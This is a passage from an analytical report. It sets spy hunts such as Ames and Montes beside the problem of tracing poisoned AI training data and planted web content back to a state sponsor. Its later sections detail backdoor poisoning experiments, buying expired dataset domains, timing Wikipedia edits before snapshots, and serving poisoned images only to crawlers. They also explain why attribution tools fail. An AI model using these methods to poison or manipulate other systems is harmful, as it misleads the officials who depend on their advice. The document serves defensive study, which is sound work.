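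The FBI had still not seen Ames with a handler. It had learned from the telephone tap that he met one in Bogotá in November, but it had no direct evidence of the meeting. Ames was due to attend a conference in Moscow in February 1994, and the FBI could not have the trip postponed again without alerting him. Agents arrested him on 21 February. He had kept papers from the KGB, including a 1989 statement listing about $1.8 million in payments to date and another $900,000 set aside for him in Moscow.

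Ames pleaded guilty in April and received a life sentence. He died in prison in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Aldrich Ames*. His betrayals had led to the execution of ten American sources. He was arrested more than eight years after the first losses and over four years after his colleague warned about the money.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes resembled the analyst in the border crisis much more than Ames did. She worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the Miami Herald's *Book reveals Pentagon searched for second Cuban spy* describes her as the agency's top Cuban military analyst. Cuba recruited her before she joined the DIA in 1985. She briefed senior officials and helped write a 1998 assessment that concluded Cuba's armed forces posed little threat to the United States.

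That conclusion suited the Cuban government, but it may also have been correct, because the Cuban military had shrunk badly after Soviet aid ended. Her reports alone could not have shown that she was a spy. Her bank account could not have shown it either, because she spied out of political conviction and accepted little money beyond expenses.

In 1996 a colleague told Scott Carmichael, a DIA security investigator, that he had a feeling Montes might be under Cuban influence. Carmichael interviewed her, found nothing he could act on and filed his notes. Meanwhile, the FBI had learned from intercepted Cuban communications that Havana had an agent in Washington, but did not know who. The clues to the agent's identity reportedly included the purchase of a Toshiba laptop and a visit to Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, in July 1996.

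The FBI spent a long time looking in the wrong places. In 2000 DIA investigators heard about the clues, and Carmichael checked which of the agency's staff had travelled to Guantánamo that month. This produced a short list that included Montes. The trip was a more useful clue than the Toshiba laptop, because thousands of people owned one and very few intelligence officials had been to Guantánamo in those few weeks. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for identifying her, and the Miami Herald calls another counterintelligence officer, Chris Simmons, a central figure.

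According to the FBI's affidavit of September 2001, FBI agents secretly entered Montes's flat that May, where they saw a short-wave radio and copied the hard drive of a Toshiba laptop. Cuba sent instructions to its agents by radio, with a woman reading out groups of five digits in Spanish. Anyone could listen, but turning the numbers into text required the right program, which the Cubans had given Montes on a disk. She typed the numbers into the laptop and used the program to decode them.

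Montes had deleted the messages from her laptop, but FBI technicians recovered part of them. They found 150 groups of five digits that exactly matched a broadcast from 6 February 1999. A match of 750 digits in the same order could not be a coincidence, so the laptop had processed that broadcast, though the match did not show who had typed in the numbers. American prosecutors had already shown, in the case of a Cuban spy ring in Miami, that Havana communicated in this way. Agents also watched Montes use public telephones to send short codes to pagers, although she owned a mobile phone.

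The FBI wanted to wait until it could catch her with a Cuban handler. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, she was about to gain access to plans for the war in Afghanistan, so agents arrested her at work on 21 September. She pleaded guilty and spent more than 20 years in prison. During the investigation, the DIA had opened a second inquiry, code-named Wrong Spirit, because it suspected that Cuba had another agent in American intelligence.

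### Searches that found the wrong people

A list of people with access helps investigators find a spy only if the spy is on it. After Ames's arrest, American officials knew that someone else had also given secrets to Moscow. These included the FBI's investigation of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, whom the KGB had warned in 1989. FBI investigators assumed that the spy worked for the CIA, and by the late 1990s they had settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on the Bloch case.

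Kelley came under suspicion partly because he had known about the Bloch investigation and lived near parks in Virginia that the spy used for dead drops. When agents secretly searched his home, they found a park map on which he had marked times for his runs, and they mistook it for a spy's notes.

The FBI also discounted evidence in Kelley's favour. He passed a polygraph, which some investigators attributed to skill. The FBI then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit to the authorities the next morning, as an innocent officer should, but investigators took this as another sign of cunning. The visit could not have cleared him if both fleeing and reporting it would have counted against him.

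The CIA put Kelley on leave for about 18 months, and FBI agents confronted his relatives, including a daughter who worked for the agency. In late 2000 investigators played the tape from the KGB file the FBI had just bought. They expected to hear Kelley but heard Robert Hanssen, who also had access to the Bloch case and lived near the same parks. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees during the search that ended with Hanssen.

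James Angleton's search for Soviet spies in the CIA did far more damage. Anatoli Golitsyn, a defector he trusted, had described a spy called "Sasha" who had served in Germany and whose surname began with K. Peter Karlow, a CIA officer born Klibanski, fitted the description, and the agency forced him out in 1963. American investigators later thought "Sasha" was Igor Orlov, an agent who had worked for the CIA in Berlin and had once used the name Kopatzky. Orlov denied it, and prosecutors never charged him. In the 1980s Congress arranged compensation for Karlow. Golitsyn's clues could fit several people, and Angleton had accepted that the spy existed before anyone had found him.

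Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don't Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* reports that the hunt paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations and ended or stalled the careers of many innocent officers. By the 1980s the agency may have overcorrected. A presidential advisory board examining the Howard case in 1986 found that officers in the Soviet division could hardly imagine one of their own committing espionage.

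### The KGB's efforts to protect Ames

The KGB also tried to mislead the investigators. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was to blame for the losses. It made an arrested source contact someone in the United States as though he were still free. Soviet officials hinted to CIA officers that the agents had been careless. By late 1986 American investigators had begun to see a possible pattern in these stories, but they did not conclude that Moscow was hiding a spy. The pattern alone could not prove that, because the KGB would also have wanted to protect a broken code or a hidden microphone.

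The most successful deception involved Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer whom the CIA called GTPROLOGUE. Orleans (2025) explains in *Beautiful in Another Context* that the KGB sent him to the CIA's Moscow station in May 1987 as a double agent. The CIA accepted him, and he became an important channel for false information. Orleans sees the case as an example of how a service can tailor a false source to pass the other side's checks. His account relies entirely on public material, some of it contradictory, and he believes the original files are still secret.

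Sandra Grimes, who worked on the Ames investigation, described two such deceptions in a talk summarised in AFCEA's *Tracking Down a CIA Mole*. The CIA realised that a man it called "Mr. X" was a fraud and dropped him. Another supposed source, apparently Zhomov, refused to meet in person. He told the CIA to leave money at particular places and to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union when he decided the time was right. Grimes and some colleagues thought he was a fraud but could not persuade their superiors. The KGB obtained large sums of money, a passport and details of how the CIA got its agents out of the country.

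The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes what is probably part of the same operation. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information about five of the cases Ames had betrayed, blaming each loss on carelessness by the source or his CIA handlers. Analysts spent much of the next two years working out whether to believe the information.

Zhomov later led Moscow's own search for American spies. Milton Bearden, a former senior CIA officer, described meeting him there in the Los Angeles Times' *No Letup in Search for ‘the 4th Man’*. Zhomov was convinced that the Americans had found Ames through an informant in Russian intelligence, not through analysis. If he was right, Ames's case would resemble Hanssen's. The Senate committee's account mentions no such informant. The CIA reviewed the text for secrets before publication, but the committee maintained that the resulting changes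 altered nothing of substance. Zhomov may have been too ready to suspect a traitor because he had spent his career looking for them.

### The losses that nobody has explained

Moscow suspected three Western sources before Ames, by his own account, had named them. On 17 May 1985 the KGB summoned Oleg Gordievsky, its London chief and a British agent, to Moscow. Four days later Sergei Bokhan, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Athens who worked for the CIA, saw a cable urging him to go home because his son was in trouble at school. A relative had just told him the boy was doing well, so he fled to the United States. That month the KGB also lured Leonid Poleshchuk, another CIA source, back from Nigeria with false news of a Moscow flat for sale. It arrested him that summer and executed him the following year.

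Ames insisted that the only people he had named before 13 June were the supposed double agents in his first envelope. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Leslie Wiser, who ran the FBI's Ames investigation, concluded that the dates did not fit. American investigators established that neither Howard nor Hanssen had known about all the sources betrayed in 1985.

The simplest explanation is that Ames was wrong about the date. He admitted drinking heavily before meetings with the KGB, and Gordievsky was convinced that Ames had betrayed him. Gordievsky was also summoned on the day Ames received his first $50,000, a large sum for information Ames considered worthless. But Ames had confessed to everything else, so he had little to gain by lying about a difference of a few weeks, and his wife's lighter sentence depended on his cooperation.

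Another possibility is a fourth American spy, and Bearden believes there was one. Viktor Cherkashin, who handled Ames in Washington, has written that this is "undeniable", though he may have been taunting the FBI. The Intercept (2022) reported on a book about the hunt for this "fourth man", whom investigators suspected of being a CIA officer. No one has been charged. The KGB may also have found some of the three on its own. After it got Gordievsky back to Moscow, it drugged him and told him he had confessed, but it did not arrest him, which suggests that it had a lead but not yet proof. He escaped to Britain that summer.

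### When the spy is wrong about the sponsor

A spy can confess truthfully and still name the wrong state if the recruitment was a false-flag one, in which the handler pretends to work for a country or cause that the target would be willing to help. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, described such a case in his memoirs. One of his agents seduced a woman who worked at a NATO headquarters in France and told her that he was a Danish intelligence officer. She was willing to help a small allied country. When her conscience troubled her and she wanted to confess to a priest, Wolf's service provided a fake Danish priest.

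If NATO's investigators had caught her, she could have passed a polygraph while blaming Denmark. The analyst in the border crisis might likewise believe he was helping a friendly government when his handler worked for the neighbour or a third state. Investigators would have to identify the sponsor from the handler, the codes and the origin of the money rather than from what he believed.

Counterintelligence services use the same trick. The FBI suspected one of its own agents, Earl Pitts, of spying for Moscow between 1987 and 1992. In 1995 it sent officers posing as Russians to recruit him again. Over the next 16 months Pitts sold them secret documents and talked about his earlier spying. His statements about the past linked him to Moscow, while the documents proved only that he was willing to spy for people he believed were Russian.

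### How long it took

Unless stated otherwise, the table measures time to arrest from when investigators first had reason to suspect the person. Fuchs and Hanssen were caught within months of a lead from the sponsor's own messages or files, while Ames and Montes remained free for years after a colleague raised doubts about them. The comparison covers only a few well-known cases and cannot include spies who were never found.

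| Spy | Years active | First decisive lead | Time from first suspicion to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941–1949 | Decrypted Soviet telegram, 1949 | About half a year |
| Günter Guillaume | 1956–1974 | Radio greetings matched to family birthdays, 1973 | About 14 months from the match |
| Edward Lee Howard | 1984–1985 | Yurchenko's debriefing, August 1985 | Never arrested; fled about seven weeks after Yurchenko defected |
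| Aldrich Ames | 1985–1994 | Bank deposits matched to meetings, 1992 | 4 years and 3 months |
| Robert Hanssen | 1979–2001, with breaks | Purchased KGB file, 2000 | About 3 months |
| Ana Montes | 1985–2001 | Clues from Cuban communications matched to travel records, 2000 | Nearly 5 years; about 1 year from the match |

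## Tracing poisoned training data to its author

Investigators searching for Ames and Montes used bank accounts, travel records and meetings with handlers. A language model has none of these, so if someone has poisoned an AI adviser's training data, investigators have to work backwards from a bad answer. They need to notice that the answer is bad, find the training documents that caused it, establish where the developer got them, find out who controlled that web page or account at the time, and link that person to a state. Computer scientists have built tools for finding the documents. The later steps depend on ordinary detective work and on whether anyone kept the right records.

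### Noticing the behaviour

Many poisoners try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Without the trigger the model works normally, so a developer who runs the usual tests may find nothing wrong.

The 250-document experiment mentioned earlier produced a backdoor of this kind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the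 attack failed. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for which the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The team also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The poisoned models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In both experiments, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

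Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning that commercial models go through, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also did not test slanted strategic advice, which may take more than 250 documents to produce. The closest earlier result they cite is a 2023 experiment in which Wan and colleagues used about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, which is easier than making it give a believable wrong estimate.

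A slant in the adviser's answers is also much easier to notice. In the border crisis, investigators might have a single estimate that turned out too low. They could ask the adviser the same question many times with different country names and see whether the estimate falls only when the neighbour is involved. A consistent drop would be evidence of a slant, but it would not show that anyone had planted the slant. The adviser could have learned it from honest coverage, most of which may have correctly described the neighbour's past exercises as harmless.

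### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given output. The obvious method is to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Testing 100 million documents this way would take 100 million training runs. It might also miss the poison, since removing one of 250 poisoned documents leaves the other 249 in place.

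Most practical methods use gradients instead. A model's loss on a text is higher when the model assigns that text a lower probability. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If a training document and a suspicious answer have similar gradients, training on the document also makes the answer more likely.

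An influence function turns this into a score. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the standard formula, which Koh and Liang introduced for this purpose in 2017:

influence = g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train is the gradient for the training document and g_answer is the gradient for the answer. H is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss as the parameters change together. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Gradient similarity is a simpler method that leaves out H and multiplies the two gradients directly.

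Suppose a model has two parameters and a slanted answer has gradient (2, −1). A document with gradient (3, −1) scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so training on it made the slanted answer more likely. A document with gradient (−1, 2) scores −4, so training on it made the answer less likely.

Real models are too large for the full calculation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers compress the gradients and approximate H. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported poor results on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed errors in the approximation and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged.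 More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

### Poison Forensics

Poisoned examples usually work as a group, and each one contributes little. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for groups, starting with the model, its complete training set, one wrong output and the exact input that produced it.

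Their program first uses gradients to estimate how the model would differ if it had not learned from each example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects. To test a cluster, it adjusts the model to "unlearn" it, so that the model has no preferred answer for those examples but still performs well on the others. The program then checks whether

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

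F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning the cluster. The input is xₐ, the wrong output is yₐ, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model is confident in the wrong output. If the condition holds, unlearning the cluster did not weaken the attack, so the program rules out those examples as the cause and repeats the process with the rest. It stops when it can't rule out any more.

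Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the program's precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) ranged from 98.4 to 99.8 per cent, and its recall (the share of poisoned examples that it flagged) ranged from 96.8 to 99.9 per cent. Influence functions scored below 69 per cent on both measures for a small image model. For a larger model with 1.3 million training images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days. Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own program, but their most effective countermeasure reduced its precision and recall by less than 4 per cent.

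However, all of the models in these tests sorted images or detected malware by choosing a label from a list, so it was clear when they were wrong. In the image tests with a visible trigger, an attacker had also poisoned a tenth of the training data, roughly 60,000 times the share used for the largest models in the gibberish experiment. The program also needs the exact input, so a government that wants to use anything like it has to record every question officials ask their AI adviser and which version answered.

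### Newer methods for language models

The best results for language models come from fine-tuning data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test close to the case of slanted advice, using planted fine-tuning examples in which the sentiment of the reply changed when the prompt began with "TY". Given a prompt that set off the behaviour, a method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Gradient methods did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. For models that complete computer code, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) proposes summarising the unsafe behaviour as a "fingerprint" and having a language model compare it with each suspect training example, without using gradients.

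Tracing bad answers to training data is harder when the two concern different subjects. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers about matters unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient similarity could connect such answers to the code, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for a model from the developer Mistral and 60.4 per cent of the time for a model from the Qwen family. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Processing all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning set took about an hour on eight specialised chips.

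Pretraining, the first and longest stage, involves far more text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model through its whole pretraining set of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages. They asked the model thousands of factual questions and looked for the passages that had most influenced its answers. Many of these passages did not state the fact. Some only made a name more familiar, or the type of answer more likely. An ordinary search that ranks passages by shared words was better at finding passages that did state the fact.

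A document can influence a slanted answer even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. For example, an accurate history of the neighbour's peaceful exercises could rank as more influential than the planted articles.

Researchers have since applied attribution to larger models, but not to the whole of a larger pretraining set. Li and colleagues applied *LoRIF* to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran attribution on models of up to 110 billion parameters, but in a speed test with only 512 training sequences. *STRIDE* (2026) checked accuracy more strictly by comparing the estimates with models trained on different subsets of the data. The largest of these models had 1.38 billion parameters, and some rival methods were too slow to finish at that size.

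| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Data traced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, 2024 | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens of pretraining text | Chang and colleagues |
| LoRIF, 2026 | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Li and colleagues |
| STRIDE, 2026 | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining text | *STRIDE* |
| dattri-LLM, 2026 | 110 billion | 512 sequences, as a speed test | Liu and colleagues |

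These tests measured speed or influence on ordinary outputs, not how well the methods find a few hundred planted documents in a pretraining set. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled study of small models, tested behaviours chosen because they should depend on particular examples. Even for these behaviours, interactions between examples mattered considerably, which makes it hard to identify a single example as the cause.

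Searching for matching text works on a larger scale. The tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with trillions of training tokens. It looks for exact matches, so small changes can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables were renamed.

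A poisoner can also keep the intended output out of the training data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues made models learn secret replies to secret prompts by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. Neither the prompts nor the replies appeared in the training text, so anyone searching it for a secret reply would find nothing.

### Ten thousand innocent documents

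Even a very accurate tracer can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones when poisoned documents are rare. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a tracer that finds all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of the clean ones would also flag about 10,000 clean documents. Only 250 of the 10,250 flagged documents, or about 2.4 per cent, would be poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the tracer could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 400,000.

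No published method has come close to this in a test on pretraining data. One of the Poison Forensics tests used 50,000 images, and its precision of 99.5 per cent means about 25 false hits among the 45,000 clean images. At the same error rate, 100 million documents would produce about 55,000 false hits, and fewer than one hit in 200 would be right. Gradient similarity would do far worse. With the better of its two results for insecure code, an average poisoned document would rank below about 13.5 million innocent ones.

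Investigators can improve these odds with a clue independent of the tracer. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from web domains that had recently changed owners, but only 1 per cent of the innocent ones did. Keeping only hits from such domains would leave the 250 and about 100 innocent documents, so roughly 71 per cent of the remaining hits would be poisoned. Carmichael narrowed the search for Montes in the same way when he checked which DIA staff had travelled to Guantánamo. But this works only if the clue applies to the poisoned documents, and investigators don't know in advance how the attacker placed them.

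Investigators could also make a copy of the model unlearn all 10,250 documents. If the slant disappeared, the cause would probably be among them, but investigators still would not know which ones somebody had planted.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Once investigators have a short list of documents, they need to know where the developer got them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways to poison a dataset without breaking into anything, and the two methods leave different records.

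The first is to buy expired web domains. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images. When they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of one dataset, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, the change made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts.

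In such a case, two developers who use the same dataset may have different images, depending on when they downloaded it. Investigators need the copy that the developer used and the date of the download. They may learn little from visiting the page now. One downloading tool accounted for most of the traffic to domains that the team bought, and it always identified itself as the same outdated version of Firefox, so an attacker could send poisoned images only to visitors with that signature and show everyone else the originals.

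The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Developers train on these complete copies of the encyclopedia, and English Wikipedia's came out on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying took most of a day and followed a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but about a third of the corrections took more than an hour. An edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers removed it from the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, and a median of 8.2 per cent in other languages, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real number lower.

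Wikipedia's edit history would be useful evidence because it shows what changed, at exactly what time and from which account. With two snapshots a month, or one about every 365 hours, an ordinary edit has about a 1 in 365 chance of falling in the last hour before its article's snapshot. If dozens of flagged edits all did, somebody almost certainly timed them. The history would not show who, since anyone can open an account under an invented name.

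### Who controlled the page

For an expired domain, the registrar, the company that sold it, holds the equivalent record. Whois, a public lookup service, can show when the domain last changed owners. A purchase after the dataset was published but before the developer downloaded it would be suspicious. The registrar may also have the buyer's name, email address and payment details, but investigators would normally need a court order or the company's cooperation to get them.

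Carlini and colleagues used such records to look for real attacks, searching for domains whose images and owner had both changed since a dataset's release. In a dataset of 3.3 million images they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. Two others looked suspicious under a stricter comparison, but their owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them. In a dataset of about 400 million images they found no sign of an attack. They could check only a sample of the domains by hand, because about three quarters had at least one changed image.

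The buyer's details may also be false. Registration data led Hartley from the handle "cpyy" to Chen Ping, but a careful officer would use an invented name and an untraceable payment method. If the attacker broke into somebody else's website or pressured its owner, the registrar would correctly identify the owner, who had no part in planning the attack. By the time anyone notices a slanted answer, the purchase may be several years old, and the registrar may have deleted its records.

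Tracing is easier when the developer knows its contributors than when the training data comes from anonymous web pages. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for identifying which participant sent the poisoned changes.

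### From a person to a state

Even when investigators know the buyer's name, they still have to establish whether a state sponsored the purchase. They can sometimes infer that a state was behind an intrusion because few others could have carried it out, but almost anyone can spend $60 on old domains. The buyer could be an intelligence officer, an activist who sympathises with the neighbour or a prankster.

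The buyer of an expired domain could be a researcher. Carlini's team bought expired domains from ten datasets and ran them for a year to count the downloads. They changed no images and explained the study on each domain's front page, but an investigator who searched only by purchase date would have flagged them. *Winter Soldier* was partly an attempt to help dataset owners prove that a developer had used their text, so hidden material in a training set may have been put there by an owner trying to detect such use, not by a state.

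The content is also weak evidence of the sponsor, since either the neighbour or a third state that wanted a war could have written the same articles. The Pravda network gives investigators more evidence than a few anonymous pages would.

Stronger evidence would have to come from the kinds of sources that exposed human spies, such as an intercepted order, a payment from an intelligence service or a defector. A defector who knew the trigger for a backdoor would be especially valuable, because investigators could test it on the model. Zabotin's telegrams about "Alek" allowed a similar check, but investigators first had to compare them with staff lists. A successful test would confirm that the defector knew about the backdoor, but it would not prove which state had ordered it, since he might have learned of another service's operation.

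### Records that would help

Developers could make these searches easier by keeping an exact copy of everything a model trained on, with the source and date of each document. The copy would preserve pages that later change, and a tracer such as Poison Forensics could not work without it. Such an archive is expensive to store, and copyright and privacy law can prevent people from sharing it. It also would not identify who put the text on a page.

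Publishers of datasets can attach a cryptographic hash to each item, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. A developer who downloads an image can recalculate its hash and discard the image if the result doesn't match the published one. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied added hashes after the team warned their maintainers. A digital signature on the whole dataset would also show who released it.

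However, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Checking hashes can also miss an attack, because if the page was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash, the poisoned copy will pass every later check.

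Access logs cover what happens after the data reach the developer. Shan and colleagues point out that an attacker could break into a server after the developer had filtered the data and before training began. A log might show which account replaced a file in that interval, but investigators would still have to find out whether the account's owner did it or somebody had stolen the password.

Delaying each Wikipedia snapshot by a day would give volunteers time to remove bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that reviewers would catch about 90 per cent of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50 per cent within five minutes. Subtle edits, such as a slanted account of a military exercise, would probably survive more often than vandalism.

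### The recruited insider

A state could also recruit somebody who handles the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an adversary might infiltrate these contractors. Material can pass through collectors, labellers and brokers before it reaches the developer. An insider at any of these companies would not have to guess which web pages a developer will collect. Carlini's team assumed that everyone who maintained or downloaded the datasets was honest, so their study does not cover this possibility.

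There is no well-documented public case of a state recruiting someone to poison a language model. If a state did this, investigators could look for a handler, payments and instructions, as they did with Ames and Montes. Access logs would provide a list of suspects. A defector or an intercepted message might supply a detail that fits only one name on the list.

The poisoned examples would also be easier to find if the insider worked on fine-tuning. Suppose he slipped 250 of them into a set of 100,000. The tracer from the earlier calculation would wrongly flag only about 10 innocent examples, so 96 per cent of the examples it flagged would be poisoned. If the developer had recorded who submitted each example, most of the flagged examples would lead to the same account.

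Investigators could still accuse the wrong person. A contractor may have copied the slanted text from the web in good faith, or a colleague may have used the contractor's account. An innocent labeller who happened to write most of the examples about the neighbour's army could look as suspicious as Brian Kelley did. A guilty labeller might have been recruited under a false flag by a handler posing as a market researcher or a peace campaigner.

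An insider with enough access could also alter the logs, so the developer would need copies that its own staff cannot change. And the developer may be in another country. In the border crisis, the government that received the bad estimate could not tap a foreign contractor's telephone or search his flat. It would have to share enough evidence to persuade the contractor's government to investigate.

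## Tracing seeded web and retrieval content to a state

A state can tamper with an AI adviser by publishing web pages that the adviser will find, without recruiting anyone inside the developer's company. This is the easiest kind of tampering to trace because the pages have to stay public to work, so anyone can read them, look up their domain records and compare them with other sites.

### From a planted page to an answer

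When an official asks about the neighbour's exercise, an adviser with web access turns the question into a search query. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model writes an answer from those passages, usually with links. To influence the answer, a planted page has to rank high enough for the system to pick it, and the model has to treat its content as true.

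A site can rank highly more easily in searches on obscure subjects. VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign manipulation online, tested how the Pravda network's French site ranked on search engines (*Portal Kombat*, 2024). The site was not among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but in October 2023 it was the top Google result for "leader palestine syndicate". An official's question about one exercise in one border district would probably be an unusual search too.

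Investigators can also test the effect of a retrieved page by blocking it and asking the question again, which is much easier than testing the effect of a training document. If the adviser's estimate averages 10 per cent over a hundred attempts with the page and 38 per cent without it, the page caused most of the error. For this test, investigators need access to the same version of the model, a list of the pages it fetched, and the text it received, which may differ from what other visitors see.

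A model could pick up the Pravda network's claims from Wikipedia without ever fetching a Pravda page. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted links to the network in many language editions of Wikipedia, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest version. VIGINUM caught one such insertion soon after 23 December 2023, when a user added two articles from the network's French site as sources to a day-old French Wikipedia entry about the naval operation in the Red Sea. Both articles came from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

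### How investigators linked the Pravda sites

VIGINUM started with the French site, pravda-fr.com, and found four others aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries. Four of the five domains were registered on the same day in June 2023. The sites had the same layout, sections and outgoing links.

They also resembled 41 sites named after towns, nearly all in Ukraine, whose source code contained "ZOV", letters that Russian forces painted on their vehicles during the invasion. The two groups used the same browser-tab icon. The town sites sat on three servers whose internet addresses all began with 178.21.15. VIGINUM requested pravda-fr.com from each of the 255 possible addresses in that range, and the one ending in 85 returned it. VIGINUM then used the servers' addresses to find 147 older sites, the first from 2013, bringing the total to 193.

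Any one of these matches could be a coincidence. The addresses belong to Reg.ru, a large Russian hosting company with many unrelated customers, and two strangers can buy the same website template. The registration times are harder to explain that way, because on 2 December 2013 someone registered 25 of the older domains less than three minutes apart, which suggests one buyer with an automated script.

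The sites' mistakes are only weak evidence of Russian speakers. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column", apparently because software had translated her surname from a Russian news agency's report, but anyone can run a Russian text through a translation program.

DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, adds better evidence about the operator. Fourteen early news sites carried the same Google AdSense code as tigerweb.ru, the website of a small web company in Crimea. The code identifies the account Google pays for advertisements on a page. A rival could try to frame someone by pasting their code into a fake site, but that person would then receive the advertising money. The early sites and the Pravda sites also fetched their articles through an identical internal interface.

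The strongest evidence against a frame-up is in old copies of some of the sites, kept by the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages. Copies from 2014 show an email address belonging to TigerWeb's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Copies from 2016 show TigerWeb's logo at the foot of the page, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Anyone framing Shevchenko would have had to start about nine years before the sites aimed at Western readers appeared.

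Outsiders can keep collecting such evidence while the network runs. CheckFirst worked out how the sites' interface delivers articles and used this to build a public dataset that updates every hour. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* put the total at more than 3.7 million articles. If an adviser cites an unfamiliar page, the adviser's operators can check within minutes whether the page belongs to the network. They could not link a new site to the network this way if it shared no server, template or account with any earlier site, and a careful service planning a single deception in a crisis would presumably build such a site.

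### TigerWeb and the Russian state

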